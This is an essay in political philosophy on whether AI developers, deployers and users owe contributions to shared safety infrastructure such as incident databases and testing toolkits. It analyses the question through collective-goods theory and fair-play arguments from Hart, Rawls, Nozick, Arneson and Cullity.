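# Who owes contributions to shared AI safety infrastructure, and on what egalitarian grounds

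## What shared AI safety infrastructure is and why its funding is a moral question

The AI Incident Database is a free public collection of reports of harm involving AI systems. Sean McGregor started it as a spreadsheet in 2018, and the Responsible AI Collaborative, which he helped found, now maintains it. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review submissions. The database held 6,173 reports in May 2026, when McGregor presented it at a workshop of NIST, the US standards agency (McGregor 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*).

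Four months earlier, McGregor (2026) had appealed for money in *Funding the AIID*. He reported that the database had more than 400,000 active users in 2025 and that central banks, intergovernmental organisations, corporations, consultants and researchers rely on it. In November of that year, visitors downloaded enough data to copy the whole database nearly 80,000 times. In December, traffic exceeded what the servers could carry for free, and the hosting bill jumped. McGregor also noticed that a Google search for the database's address returned a first page full of advertisements, and he suggested that the companies paying Google for them sponsor the database instead. Nothing obliges these companies to do so, and they can keep using the database for free as long as somebody else keeps it running.

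The database is one piece of shared AI safety infrastructure, which consists of the tools, data, standards and bodies that reduce AI risk and serve more parties than the one that built or paid for them. The moral question is whether the organisations and people who make, sell and use AI systems have a duty to help maintain this infrastructure, and whether any such duty has to do with equality, for instance because they produce a common good together and none of them may leave the work to the rest. Philosophers have long argued about what people owe for goods that others provide, and AI policy writers have argued about reporting, testing and audits. Very little published work combines the two, so anyone who wants a moral argument about AI infrastructure mostly has to adapt one that philosophers made for other cases.

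### The main kinds

One kind of shared AI safety infrastructure is software for testing models. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, and a serious one takes a lot of programming to set up. Inspect is a toolkit for that programming. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, released it as open-source software in May 2024. Testers can use it to set up repeatable, multi-step tasks, score the results, compare models and keep detailed logs. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, Apollo Research, which evaluates models for dangerous behaviour, gave up its own testing framework after a three-month trial of Inspect because the toolkit had features that "would take us months to build ourselves". METR, a research nonprofit that measures what advanced models can do, has built its own testing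 platform on top of Inspect and sends improvements back.

More than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's main code. In 2024, when there were a little over 50 contributors, UK AISI already counted frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable models) and other governments' safety institutes among them. *Inspect*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, describes the tool as open to start-ups, academics, AI developers and governments.

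A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, so different testers can compare models in the same way. Inspect Evals, a companion to Inspect, is a collection of more than 200 ready-made evaluations that cover many open benchmarks in coding, reasoning, knowledge and behaviour. Inspect is the software that runs the tests, while benchmarks are the tests themselves. They are easy to confuse because people use them together.

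Incident databases collect reports of what goes wrong after AI systems are released. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 new incidents in the AI Incident Database from May through July 2026; several reports may describe the same incident. The AI Incident Tracker, described in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), uses language models to classify the database's reports under five schemes so that policymakers can follow trends.

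Companies also warn one another about dangers they would not want to publish. In March 2025 the member firms of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large AI developers, signed an agreement to share such warnings. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three categories: weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. By February 2026 the members had exchanged, among other things, collections of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards. The channel was still for members only, though the Forum's *Progress Update* (2026) announced plans to try it with outsiders, "starting with other frontier AI companies".

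In early 2026, the US government was still developing its own channel, a centre where agencies and companies could swap reports of AI-related cyber threats (Nextgov, *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, 2026). Neither channel serves as an incident database. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) treats the three activities in its title as separate tools, and warns that a scheme that combines them may be too broad to act on or too narrow for real oversight.

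Safety research counts as shared infrastructure when other people can use the results. A current example is the AI Safety Fund, a grant programme. The Frontier Model Forum announced its newest grantees in December 2025. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlines a larger "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. The project would bring leading researchers together and give them computing power and access to advanced models.

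The last part of this infrastructure is the bodies that do the testing. METR and Apollo Research are independent evaluators that test models built by other organisations. UK AISI is a public AI safety institute, and its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hoped to launch a standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. It would support outside testers and set qualifications for auditors, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* (2026), which relays the same reporting.

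### What upkeep takes

Most of these things are expensive to maintain, though cheap to copy. Labour is a large part of the expense. McGregor lists what donations to the database pay for: finding and labelling new incidents, hosting, code repairs, and research into how to catalogue incidents. Automation may reduce the labelling work, but people first have to check that it labels accurately. For its pilot study, MIT had to recruit expert reviewers so that it could compare their classifications with those of eight language models.

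Testing the most capable models also takes computing power. According to UK AISI's playbook, running evaluations at scale with a toolkit like Inspect requires an isolated environment for untrusted code, a system for managing and auditing calls to model providers, and hardware to host models locally. For the largest models with public weights, that hardware is on the scale of a supercomputer. UK AISI adds that teams rarely document this work and that each new team tends to rebuild it from scratch. In the US, some people in the group planning the new standards body reportedly think that CAISI has too few resources to test frontier models thoroughly.

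Money does not buy everything on the list. An evaluator needs access to the model, which the developer controls, and Ho and colleagues expected their proposed project to struggle to get it. They also doubted that it would be worth drawing safety researchers away from the leading labs. Data is even harder to obtain. Companies are best placed to explain why their own systems failed, but McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, thinks they keep the explanations to themselves because a plaintiff's lawyer could use an honest written account of a harm against them. A party can therefore contribute cash, staff time, computing power, access or information, and the contribution that is easiest for a given company may not be the one that is missing.

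### A firm's own safety work

In December 2026 the White House set out what six technology companies had agreed to do under a voluntary accord on AI. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models by the end of the month, and have minimum internal controls in place by the end of January. These measures may be valuable, but they are not shared infrastructure as they stand, because each company would be checking its own models.

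A firm's safety work on its own product also benefits outsiders, since a chatbot with fewer faults harms fewer people, but outsiders cannot apply that work to a different model. If the firm publishes the tests it used, they can, and the tests become part of the shared infrastructure. Similarly, an audit of one company's model is that company's own safety work, while a standard for who is competent to audit any company serves all of them. Some cases are borderline, such as a technical report that describes a test but leaves out the questions, but classifying every one is not very important.

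### Developers, deployers and users

A developer is an organisation that trains an AI model or releases it to others. A deployer puts a model, its own or another's, into a product or service. A user is a person or organisation that uses such a product or service without offering it to others. One firm can fill all three roles. A large technology company may train a model, sell a chatbot that runs on it, and have its accountants use a rival's assistant. Governments also deploy AI, and McGregor told the NIST workshop that they do so extensively enough to have their own interest in collecting records of accidents and failures.

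In *AI Governance Roundtable #1*, Norhashim reports on a Singapore discussion among industry, government and academia about who should answer for AI failures. Developers want to market their models without being liable for what deployers do with them, and to protect their trade secrets. Deployers want to avoid responsibility for faults they could not control. Users want protection, but they mostly accept the deployer's terms, and they have so little control that they can lose any sense of responsibility. Deployers increasingly fine-tune models on their own data, which makes the line between developer and deployer less clear, and the roundtable took this as a reason to spread responsibility more evenly between the two. The roundtable dealt with blame and liability after a failure, and the same division may not apply to paying for shared tools beforehand.

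### Collective goods and free riding

The vocabulary for the funding problem comes from economics and political philosophy, and it has nothing to do with AI in particular.

A *collective good* is a good that, once produced for a group, is available to all its members, whether or not they paid for it. A street lamp, for example, lights the street for every resident, including any who refused to contribute.

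A good is *nonrival* if one party can enjoy it without leaving less for others, as with a weather forecast. A good is *nonexcludable* if its providers cannot shut out non-payers at reasonable cost, as with fireworks over a harbour. The two properties often occur together, but a good can have only one of them. A subscription television series is nonrival, but the broadcaster can easily exclude non-payers. Fish in the open sea are nonexcludable but rival, because nobody can keep other boats away and every catch leaves fewer fish.

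A *compulsory good* is one that members of a group cannot avoid receiving, once it exists, without an unreasonable burden. A flood wall protects every house behind it, and an owner who dislikes the wall can escape its protection only by moving. A public park is not a compulsory good, because people can stay out of it. This matters morally because it is harder to say that someone has accepted a benefit they could not refuse.

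*Free riding* means benefiting from a good that others pay to produce while not contributing oneself. The term leaves open whether this is unfair. On this definition, a householder who lives behind the flood wall and pretends to be poor to avoid contributing is free riding, and so is a two-year-old next door.

How well this fits AI infrastructure depends on the kind of infrastructure. Anyone can download Inspect, but access to the Frontier Model Forum's channel is restricted.

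An invented example shows why such goods are hard to fund even when everybody values them. Twelve firms use a testing tool that costs £600,000 a year to maintain and is worth £100,000 a year to each of them. Together they gain £1.2 million, twice the cost. If they split the bill equally, each pays £50,000 and comes out £50,000 ahead. But no firm would maintain the tool alone, because it would pay £600,000 for a benefit of £100,000. And once the other eleven are paying, the twelfth does better by stopping. If the tool gets worse in proportion to the missing money, that firm loses about £8,300 in value but saves £50,000. Every firm has the same incentive, and if all twelve stop paying, the tool disappears.

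### Four questions

The calculation covers only what is profitable, so it doesn't settle what the twelfth firm owes. People arguing about funding tend to infer that because everyone would be better off if all contributed, each ought to contribute, and that the state may therefore charge them. This reasoning involves at least four separate questions, and answering yes to one leaves the others open. For example, an insurer might run a claims chatbot on another company's model and have risk staff who consult the AI Incident Database every week, but never have given the database any money.

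It may be prudent for the insurer to pay. McGregor offers sponsors early and guaranteed access to data, a say in how the database develops and some publicity, and if those are worth the fee, the insurer should buy them. The design of a shared scheme can also affect whether contributing is prudent. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose that only developers who contribute safety information should receive it from the others, because this encourages developers to join and stops those who stay out from free riding. Both reasons concern incentives. The rule doesn't settle whether a developer that declines to join, and accepts that it will get nothing, wrongs anybody.

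The insurer might have a duty to pay even where paying is a bad bargain. McGregor advises companies to collect incident data internally and have their own lawyers turn it into engineering requirements, in a way that does not add to their liabilities. This is prudent for a company worried about lawsuits, but it does not address whether the company has a duty to give other developers, or the public, a fuller account of what went wrong. The legal risk still matters in deciding how much such a duty could reasonably demand.

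If the insurer has a duty to contribute, it could owe that duty to any of several groups, including the people who maintain the database, the other organisations that fund it, and the people a faulty chatbot might hurt. Whichever group is owed the duty has grounds to complain if the insurer gives nothing, and can also excuse it from giving. The other funders can therefore excuse the insurer if it owes the money to them, but not if it owes the money to the people at risk.

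Whether anyone may compel the insurer to pay is a separate question from whether it has a duty to pay. Nobody may enforce some duties, such as a guest's duty to thank the host, and a legislature may tax a firm that had no duty to give anything before the tax existed. An argument for compulsion therefore needs its own premises about who has the authority to demand payment, what collecting it would cost, and how much harm would follow if the insurer and others like it kept their money.

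The second question raises a further one about the ground of the duty, meaning whatever explains why the duty holds. A ground is egalitarian if it appeals to the equal standing of the parties, or to equality in what they bear or receive. For example, the duty has an egalitarian ground if the insurer should pay because the others are its equals and it has no claim to live off their work. If it should pay because the money will prevent injuries, the ground is not egalitarian, even if the amount owed is the same.

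## Whether AI safety infrastructure is a jointly produced collective good

A duty to contribute to shared safety infrastructure can come from cooperation only if the parties all receive the infrastructure and produce it together. Some kinds of infrastructure meet these conditions better than others, so an argument that works for one kind may fail for another. For example, anybody can use a published test, but a single organisation may have written it. An outside evaluation of an unreleased model needs work from at least two organisations, but the results may go only to the developer.

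### Which kinds are collective goods

Definitions of a public good vary, but each usually draws on a few of the seven features that Cullity (1995) lists in *Moral free riding*. His cases include bus fares and a polluted fishing lake. The table applies his list to three kinds of AI infrastructure and to the lower risk of catastrophe that the infrastructure is supposed to bring about.

| Feature | What it requires | Published test | Evaluator's working hours | Members-only threat channel | Lower catastrophic risk |
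|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jointness in supply | If one member of the group can have it, the rest can too, at no cost to them | Yes | No | Among members | Yes |
| Nonexcludability | Keeping anyone out would cost too much | Yes, once public | No | No | Yes |
| Jointness in consumption | One party's use leaves as much for the others | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Nonrivalness | One party's enjoyment leaves the others' benefit intact | Mostly | No | Mostly | Yes |
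| Compulsoriness | Once anyone has it, avoiding it costs too much | No | No | No | Yes |
| Equality | Everyone gets the same amount | Yes, as a file | No | Among members | No |
| Indivisibility | Several parties can each consume the whole output | Yes | No | Among members | Yes |

Cullity separates jointness in consumption from nonrivalness, and a published test for AI models illustrates why. The test is joint in consumption because a thousand developers can copy the questions without using any of them up. But it can still be rival. If one developer trains its model on the questions, the model may pass from memory, and outsiders learn little by comparing its score with those of other models.

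An evaluator's working hours have none of the seven features. Hours spent testing one company's model can't be spent testing another's. Free riding is still possible, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives the example of tax-funded health care. The provider could turn non-payers away, and each extra patient costs money, yet people still have an incentive to evade the taxes that fund the service. Independent evaluators might have the same problem if a common fund paid them to test every developer's models, including those of developers that had contributed nothing.

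A members-only channel is a club good: nonrival but excludable. Outsiders can't free ride on the Frontier Model Forum's warnings because they don't receive them, but a member can free ride by reading the other firms' warnings and sending none.

A lower risk of AI catastrophe is the clearest case of a compulsory good, because nobody can opt out of it, not even firms that have never heard of the tools that reduced the risk. People who were in more danger benefit more.

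Cullity thinks the incentive problem requires only jointness in supply, which lets people get the good without paying once it exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "free availability" and uses "joint supply" only for goods that cost nothing extra to supply to one more consumer. The AI Incident Database is freely available, but its December 2025 hosting bill shows that extra consumers can be expensive.

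Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (March 2025), found a similar mixture in AI safety worldwide. They think the protection itself has the character of a public good because its benefits cross borders. But many of the inputs, such as computing power, research money and specialist staff, are scarce and rival, and whoever controls them can withhold them. Safety knowledge is easier to share, although intellectual property rules may restrict it for a while. They conclude that no single public-good framing fits AI safety perfectly, and they end with research questions instead of policy recommendations.

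One of their worries is that safety work often overlaps with capability work. Better tools for interpreting what happens inside a model might help people oversee it, but might also help them build riskier applications, so a government that shares the tools may strengthen a rival. They think that testing protocols and incident response procedures separate fairly cleanly from capability work, while much research on aligning advanced models does not.

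They also warn that calling AI safety a global public good could dilute the accountability of leading developers and states. People can now argue that these few actors should make AI safe because they have the power to do so. If safety becomes everyone's responsibility, leading developers and states may find it easier to wait for others to act. Part of the worry comes from climate politics, where critics have objected to treaties that give countries equal responsibility for a problem they caused unequally. Safety may still be a collective good, but the warning means that a developer's payment towards a shared tool can't replace what it owes for the safety of its own models.

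### Five developers and one tool

Suppose five developers can each pay $10 million towards a shared testing tool, and each payment is worth $4 million to every one of them, including the payer. Each $10 million payment then produces $20 million in total benefits. The table shows one developer's gain or loss in millions of dollars.

| Number of others who pay | If it pays | If it doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
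| 0 | −6 | 0 |
| 1 | −2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 10 | 16 |

In every row, a developer that keeps its money saves 10 and loses 4, so it ends up 6 better off. As with the twelve firms in the earlier example, all five therefore keep their money and end up with 0, though each could have had 10. If a single developer drops out of full funding, it gains 6 and the other four lose a total of 16.

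Each developer's result is 0.4 times the total paid, minus its own payment. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) gives the general condition for games of this type. If every dollar paid returns between 1/*n* of a dollar and a dollar to each of *n* parties, each party does best by paying nothing, but the group does best when everyone pays in full. For five developers, that range is 20 cents to a dollar. Below 20 cents, the tool costs more than it is worth to all five combined, and above a dollar, any one of them would pay for it alone.

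If only three developers pay, they come out 2 ahead, and the two that pay nothing come out 12 ahead. People complain about free riding in cases like this. If nobody pays, the incentive problem is at its worst, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody is free riding because no one has produced anything to free ride on.

The example's least realistic assumption may be that all the benefits go to developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many harms from AI fall on third parties, such as the victims of fake intimate images, so companies may have too little incentive to invest in preventing them. Suppose each payment is worth only $1 million to each developer, but also saves the public $40 million in injuries. If all five pay, each developer spends $10 million and gets $5 million back. The payments are still well worth making overall,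 but the developers no longer gain from cooperating.

Climate change has the same complication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as a free-rider problem among nations, all of which eventually lose if none cuts emissions. Among individuals it is worse than a free-rider problem, because people who are old and rich now can leave most of the burden to later generations.

Developers have some shared stake in safety. According to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), one developer's carelessness could devastate the entire industry, for example by causing an accident that destroys public trust. How the benefits of a particular tool are divided between developers and everyone else is an empirical question. If developers get very little of the benefit, a cooperative argument works only if the group includes the public.

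### How contributions combine

The example also assumes that payments add up, so a dollar from one developer is as good as a dollar from another. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1983) compares this assumption with two alternatives. Under a weakest-link rule, the amount of the good depends on the smallest contribution, as when each person looks after one link of a chain. Under a best-shot rule, it depends on the largest, as when many people try for a single prize that would benefit them all.

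These rules change the five developers' problem. Suppose only the smallest payment counts, and five payments of $10 million still give each developer $20 million in benefits. If all five pay, each gains $10 million. A developer that alone refuses to pay now gains nothing instead of $16 million, because it eliminates everyone's benefit, including its own. No developer therefore has a reason to stop paying while the others pay. But a developer that pays alone loses $10 million, so each needs some assurance that the other four will pay.

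Now suppose that only the largest payment counts, which is the best-shot rule. One $10 million payment buys a tool worth $20 million to each of the five developers. The payer gains $10 million, the others gain $20 million each, and any second payment is wasted, so each developer would rather another paid. If the tool cost $30 million, no single developer would buy it, although the five together would get $100 million in benefits. This fits Hirshleifer's general result that the shortfall tends to be milder than usual under the weakest-link rule and worse under the best-shot rule.

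In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Scott Barrett sorts global public goods in much the same way. According to a review by Anomaly (2009), polio eradication is a weakest-link good because one country can prevent it, while a single capable country could deflect an asteroid. Slowing climate change depends on the combined effort of many countries, but it doesn't require a contribution from one as small as Monaco.

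AI infrastructure has examples of all three. Incident reports mostly add up, so a database with a missing report has a gap but still works. A testing toolkit is closer to best-shot, because one very good toolkit can be more useful than ten mediocre ones. This is roughly why Apollo Research gave up its own framework for Inspect. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that breakthroughs in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check how a system behaves, could also be best-shot. Their weakest-link example is basic monitoring in every country where people develop or deploy AI.

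The weakest-link rule makes free riding self-defeating when the parties are alike. When they differ, Varian shows in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the one that benefits least relative to its cost sets the level for everyone. Suppose safety costs the fifth developer $25 million because it is behind in a race and delay is expensive. By skipping the work, it saves $25 million and loses only $20 million, while the other four lose $20 million each. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts a similar result for a competitive AI industry, where a firm that skimps on safety leaves most of the cost to its rivals.

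Laboratory experiments by Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, strongly confirmed that free riding is lowest under the weakest-link rule and highest under the best-shot rule. But their participants moved in sequence. In Varian's two-party model, taking turns removes the bad weakest-link outcomes in which each party holds back because it expects the other to. Developers that set their safety budgets without seeing each other's may therefore do worse than the participants did.

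Real cases can be mixtures. In a later correction, Hirshleifer describes a range between the sum and the weakest link, in which every contribution counts but smaller ones count for more. Catastrophic risk plausibly belongs in that range, since a careless developer can undo much of the risk reduction a careful one achieves.

Barrett also lists goods that depend on mutual restraint and goods that depend on coordination. *Friendly AI as a global public good* (Grace, 2016) reproduces his table and applies it to a future in which governments lead AI development. In that future, solving the technical problem of controlling a very powerful AI system is a best-shot good, while avoiding a race to build one requires restraint from every country. A common format for incident reports would be a coordination good. Barrett thinks such goods are easy to enforce once enough parties have joined, since each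 benefits from doing what the others do.

Restraint matters for infrastructure because racing can undo part of the safety it provides. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), AI labs respond to more effective safety work by racing faster, which cancels 26–34% of the safety gain. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines when profit-maximising firms would slow down without government intervention, and finds that racing remains a possible outcome even when safety progresses very fast. Both results come from theoretical models, so the percentages are not estimates for real companies. If the models are roughly right, though, a developer that pays for shared tools while speeding up its own research may be contributing less than its payment suggests.

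### What each party supplies

A good is jointly produced when several parties contribute to making it and none supplies it alone. The AI Incident Database fits this definition well because it depends on reporters, editors and donors. The Inspect toolkit fits less well because UK AISI released it on its own, and many outside contributors improved something that already existed. A tool can therefore start as one organisation's gift and later become a joint product.

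An outside evaluation of a private model is about as jointly produced as anything on the list. It needs a test, people to run it, and access to the model, and if any of these is missing, the others are nearly useless. The developer controls access. *Position* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), which argues for public AI infrastructure, describes how this limits evaluators. Developers may monitor what an evaluator does and can revoke access. Evaluators often can't verify which version of a model they are testing, or whether it behaves the same way for customers. Without the training data and methods, they can only study outputs, which isn't enough to verify a developer's safety claims.

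Developers also benefit a lot from tools that outsiders build. Tan and colleagues note that an evaluation suite from EleutherAI, an open research group, has become a de facto industry standard. They argue that large firms with closed models often get the value of such community tools. This is evidence that the tools matter to developers, though the paper does not measure how much safer they make anyone's models.

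Deployers can supply knowledge of how a model behaves in a particular job. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models how a deployer's safety work interacts with a developer's. The developer first brings a general-purpose model to some level of safety. The deployer, a specialist firm, then adapts it, possibly making it safer. The two share the revenue, but both get nothing if either refuses to take part. Each pays for the safety it adds, and the cost grows with the square of the amount.

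An example with invented numbers shows how regulating only one firm can make a product less safe. Suppose each unit of safety brings each firm revenue of 1, and adding *s* units costs a firm ½*s*². Each firm then adds one unit, because adding more would cost it more than it earns. The product reaches a safety level of 2, and each firm makes a profit of 1.5. Now a regulator requires the specialist alone to deliver at least 1.8. The developer can add nothing and leave all 1.8 units to the specialist. If they share the revenue as before, the developer's profit rises to 1.8, the specialist's falls to 0.18, and the product's safety level falls from 2 to 1.8.

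Laufer and colleagues show that this backfiring occurs across a wide range of settings in their model, and that suitable requirements on both firms can prevent it and even leave both better off. The model isn't based on field data, and it concerns the safety of a product, not of shared infrastructure. But the same thing could happen with infrastructure, since one party's contribution may replace another's instead of adding to it. For example, a fund that pays deployers to test models thoroughly might lead developers to test less before release.

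Incident reports can come from any of the three groups. A user may see the harm, the deployer may know what its product was doing at the time, and the developer may be the only one able to explain why the model behaved as it did. A flaw report, which describes a weakness before it has caused harm, can be just as useful. But if a user sends it privately to one company, which quietly fixes its own model, the report improves that product but adds nothing to the shared infrastructure. It becomes a shared input when the company passes it on or the user publishes it.

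### Usage data and other by-products

Users also supply data just by using a product. Programmers who work with an AI coding assistant, for example, correct its mistakes and tell it what they wanted. Tan and colleagues call this a kind of "implicit data labour" because it gives the company valuable records of people's preferences and methods. They add that users who get AI for free may be providing their data in exchange. But platforms typically keep this data to themselves, and even labs that train open models often struggle to get usage data from the firms that deploy them. So the data may make a company's own model better or safer without helping anyone else test theirs.

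Any one user's contribution is probably tiny. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar 2023) argues that a person who threatened to withhold their data would have almost no bargaining power, since a few data points likely make no significant difference to a model. It also cites research in which model-generated feedback gave better results than human feedback alone, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. The paper is about training and is three years old, so it doesn't settle how much user data adds to safety tests today. A negligible effect also does not by itself disqualify a contribution, just as one person's taxes still count as a contribution to a police service even though they make no visible difference to it.

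A harder problem is that users don't usually mean to contribute to safety. Cullity discusses a similar problem about benefits. In his example, fishermen clean up a lake to protect their livelihoods, and one who refused to help later finds treasure inside a fish that the clean-up has made livelier. Cullity thinks the treasure is irrelevant to whether this fisherman has been unfair, because the others weren't cooperating to find treasure, and only benefits that the scheme aims to produce count.

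This applies to some of what developers gain. If a developer uses a shared incident database to find ideas for a profitable new product, the profit is like the treasure, and it shouldn't count as a benefit of the safety scheme in deciding whether the developer owes money for the scheme. A test of coding ability is a less clear case, because a toolkit like Inspect is meant to measure capabilities as well as dangers.

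Cullity does not apply the test to contributions, but there is a good reason to. If every input counted as a contribution, a criminal who attacked a chatbot would be contributing to safety whenever the company added the attack to a shared collection of tests. So would a person whom the chatbot injured, just because the injury was recorded in the incident database. The injured person may well have a claim to compensation, but it would be strange to call the injury their share of the work.

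People don't have to care about the final good to help produce it. A worker who sews airbags for the wages still helps to produce car safety. Unlike the attacker, the worker has a part in an arrangement for producing the good. On this view, ordinary usage data is an input to safety work but not a contribution to a shared scheme, even if it turns out to be useful. It becomes a contribution if, for example, users agree to let a company pass their conversations to independent evaluators and the company does so, even if most of them agreed only to get a discount.

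## The duty not to free ride on others' safety work

If some organisations contribute to shared safety infrastructure while others only benefit from it, the contributors may complain of unfairness. Their complaint relies on the principle of fair play, which holds that those who benefit from others' contributions to a scheme owe a fair share themselves. Philosophers have mostly used the principle to explain why people ought to obey the law even though few ever agreed to. They disagree about whether it covers people who never asked for the benefits. This disagreement matters for AI because some developers choose to benefit, for example by downloading a shared tool, while others may become safer through other people's work without choosing anything.

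### From Hart to Rawls

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the principle its first concise statement in "Are There Any Natural Rights?" (1955). He argued that when several people run a joint enterprise under rules that restrict their liberty, those who have obeyed the rules when required have a right that the people who benefited do the same. Officials may have authority to enforce the rules, but members owe the duty to obey to one another. On this view, if several firms fund a testing scheme, a firm that benefits and gives nothing wrongs the firms that fund it.

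John Rawls added conditions in a 1964 essay on the duty to obey the law. On his version, a person owes their part in a scheme if:

- the scheme is just and benefits its members;
- its benefits depend on everyone, or nearly everyone, cooperating;
- cooperating requires some sacrifice, or at least restricts each person's liberty;
- a person who doesn't cooperate can still share in the gains as long as nearly all the others do;
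- the person has accepted the benefits.

Rawls shortened the list to two conditions in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). The institution must be just, and the person must have voluntarily accepted its benefits or used the opportunities it offers. He no longer used the principle to explain why citizens should obey the state, because they can't avoid most of what the state provides.

Simmons (1979), in *The Principle of Fair Play*, compares Hart's and Rawls's accounts and thinks Rawls's most important addition is the requirement that a person accept the benefits. He imagines a mad doctor who kidnaps him and injects him with a drug that makes him cleverer and stronger. Simmons has benefited, but he hasn't accepted the benefit.

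Simmons is less convinced by some of the other conditions. Suppose a town bans evening lawn-watering to keep up the water pressure, although the pressure would hold even if half the residents watered. Rawls's 1964 version of the duty doesn't apply, because the benefit doesn't depend on nearly everyone cooperating. Simmons thinks a resident who secretly waters still treats those who hold back unfairly. An incident database can likewise function even when half of its heaviest users contribute nothing. If Simmons is right, those users can't excuse themselves by pointing out that the database still works.

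He also doubts that the whole scheme has to be just before anyone owes it a contribution. The best reason he can find for this condition is that nobody should carry a full share of the burdens in return for less than a fair share of the benefits. But that excuses only the people the scheme shortchanges. If a shared testing body served a large developer well but neglected small ones, the large developer couldn't use that neglect as a reason not to contribute, though the small developers might owe less.

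### Nozick's objection

Robert Nozick attacked Hart's version in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In one example, some neighbours set up a public address system to entertain the area and then demand that everybody take a turn as disc jockey. In another, people throw books into houses and ask the occupants for money. Nozick thinks the occupants can fairly refuse and that the people demanding payment are behaving unfairly. Otherwise anyone could put strangers in debt by doing them favours. In an AI version, an association of large developers might publish a safety standard and bill every start-up in the world for the benefit.

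Rawls's later version avoids the objection because the occupants haven't accepted the books. But it also excuses people who benefit from a flood wall or an army, which they can't accept or refuse. Several philosophers have therefore tried to explain why only some unrequested benefits create duties.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their view with a village threatened by tigers. The villagers propose that everyone help collect wood for a protective fence, and one of them refuses. This looks worse than refusing to be a disc jockey, because the fence is clearly worth the effort to each villager and nobody can build one that protects only the people who want it. A bookseller, by contrast, can ask people whether they want a book before giving them one.

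Richard Arneson turned these differences into conditions in 1982. His principle covers an established scheme of cooperation that supplies a nonexcludable good. The good must be worth the burden to each recipient, and the scheme must divide the burdens fairly. Each recipient must have accepted the good voluntarily, unless voluntary acceptance was impossible. It must also be infeasible to get everyone to contribute by offering private rewards. When all these conditions hold, those who have contributed their share have a right that the other beneficiaries contribute theirs.

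The condition about private rewards matters for the AI Incident Database, which already rewards its sponsors. If such rewards could induce every beneficiary to pay its share, Arneson's principle would give the existing funders no right to demand anything. The database's appeal for money suggests that its rewards have not been enough so far, but better ones might still work.

Klosko (2009), in *Cosmopolitanism, Political Obligation, and the Welfare State*, focuses on goods that people can hardly live without, such as defence, law and order, and public health. He thinks people who receive such a good must help provide it, whether or not they would have agreed to receive it, if it is worth the burden of providing it, indispensable to a satisfactory life and fairly distributed. Since nearly everybody needs the good, anyone who wants an exemption must point to a morally relevant difference between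 themselves and the rest. Klosko suggests that a pacifist might be able to do this, as might a hypothetical person who can't be physically injured.

Few AI safety tools are indispensable to a satisfactory life. A company might find a testing toolkit very convenient, but most people have never heard of it and would get by without it. Protection from an AI catastrophe would be indispensable if the danger is serious enough. In 2009 Klosko thought global public goods were not yet essential in the way national ones were, but he allowed that climate change, disease, nuclear proliferation or terrorism could make them so. AI could plausibly do the same. His argument would then support a duty to help reduce the danger, but showing that a particular tool reduces it would take further evidence.

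### Cullity's three cases and three conditions

Cullity objects that Arneson's principle doesn't cover the most ordinary free rider. His Fare-Evader lives in a town where passengers buy and cancel their own bus tickets on an honour system, and she rides without paying. The town could keep non-payers off its buses, so the good is excludable and the principle doesn't apply, yet she is plainly being unfair.

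In the case of the Enterprising Elves, a man leaves his shoes outside his newly carpeted house. In the morning he finds them beautifully repaired, with a bill. Cullity agrees with Nozick that the man may fairly refuse to pay, even if the price is reasonable.

The Recalcitrant Fisherman is the man, mentioned earlier, who won't stop polluting the lake or help the others clean it up. He says he never asked for their help and is carrying on as he always has: "If you don't want to benefit me find another lake." Cullity thinks the fisherman is being unfair, but admits that the example is controversial.

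To fit all three judgements, Cullity proposes that a person who receives benefits from a scheme acts unfairly by not doing what it requires in return, provided that:

1. the practice of taking part in the scheme is a net benefit to her;
2. practically everyone would not end up worse off if people also treated as binding every other demand that fairness would then commit them to treating as binding;
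3. her refusal is not itself a legitimate moral objection to the scheme.

Her net benefit is what she gains from other people's participation, minus the burden of complying herself and any harms for which the participants are responsible. If cleaning the lake for the fish made it unsafe for the fisherman's family to swim in, that would count in his favour. The net benefit also excludes any gain that comes from people ignoring the scheme. Cullity imagines a substance that poisons the fish in large amounts but keeps them alive in moderate amounts. A total ban then works only because some fishermen ignore it, so one of them can reply that he owes more to those who ignore the ban than to those who comply.

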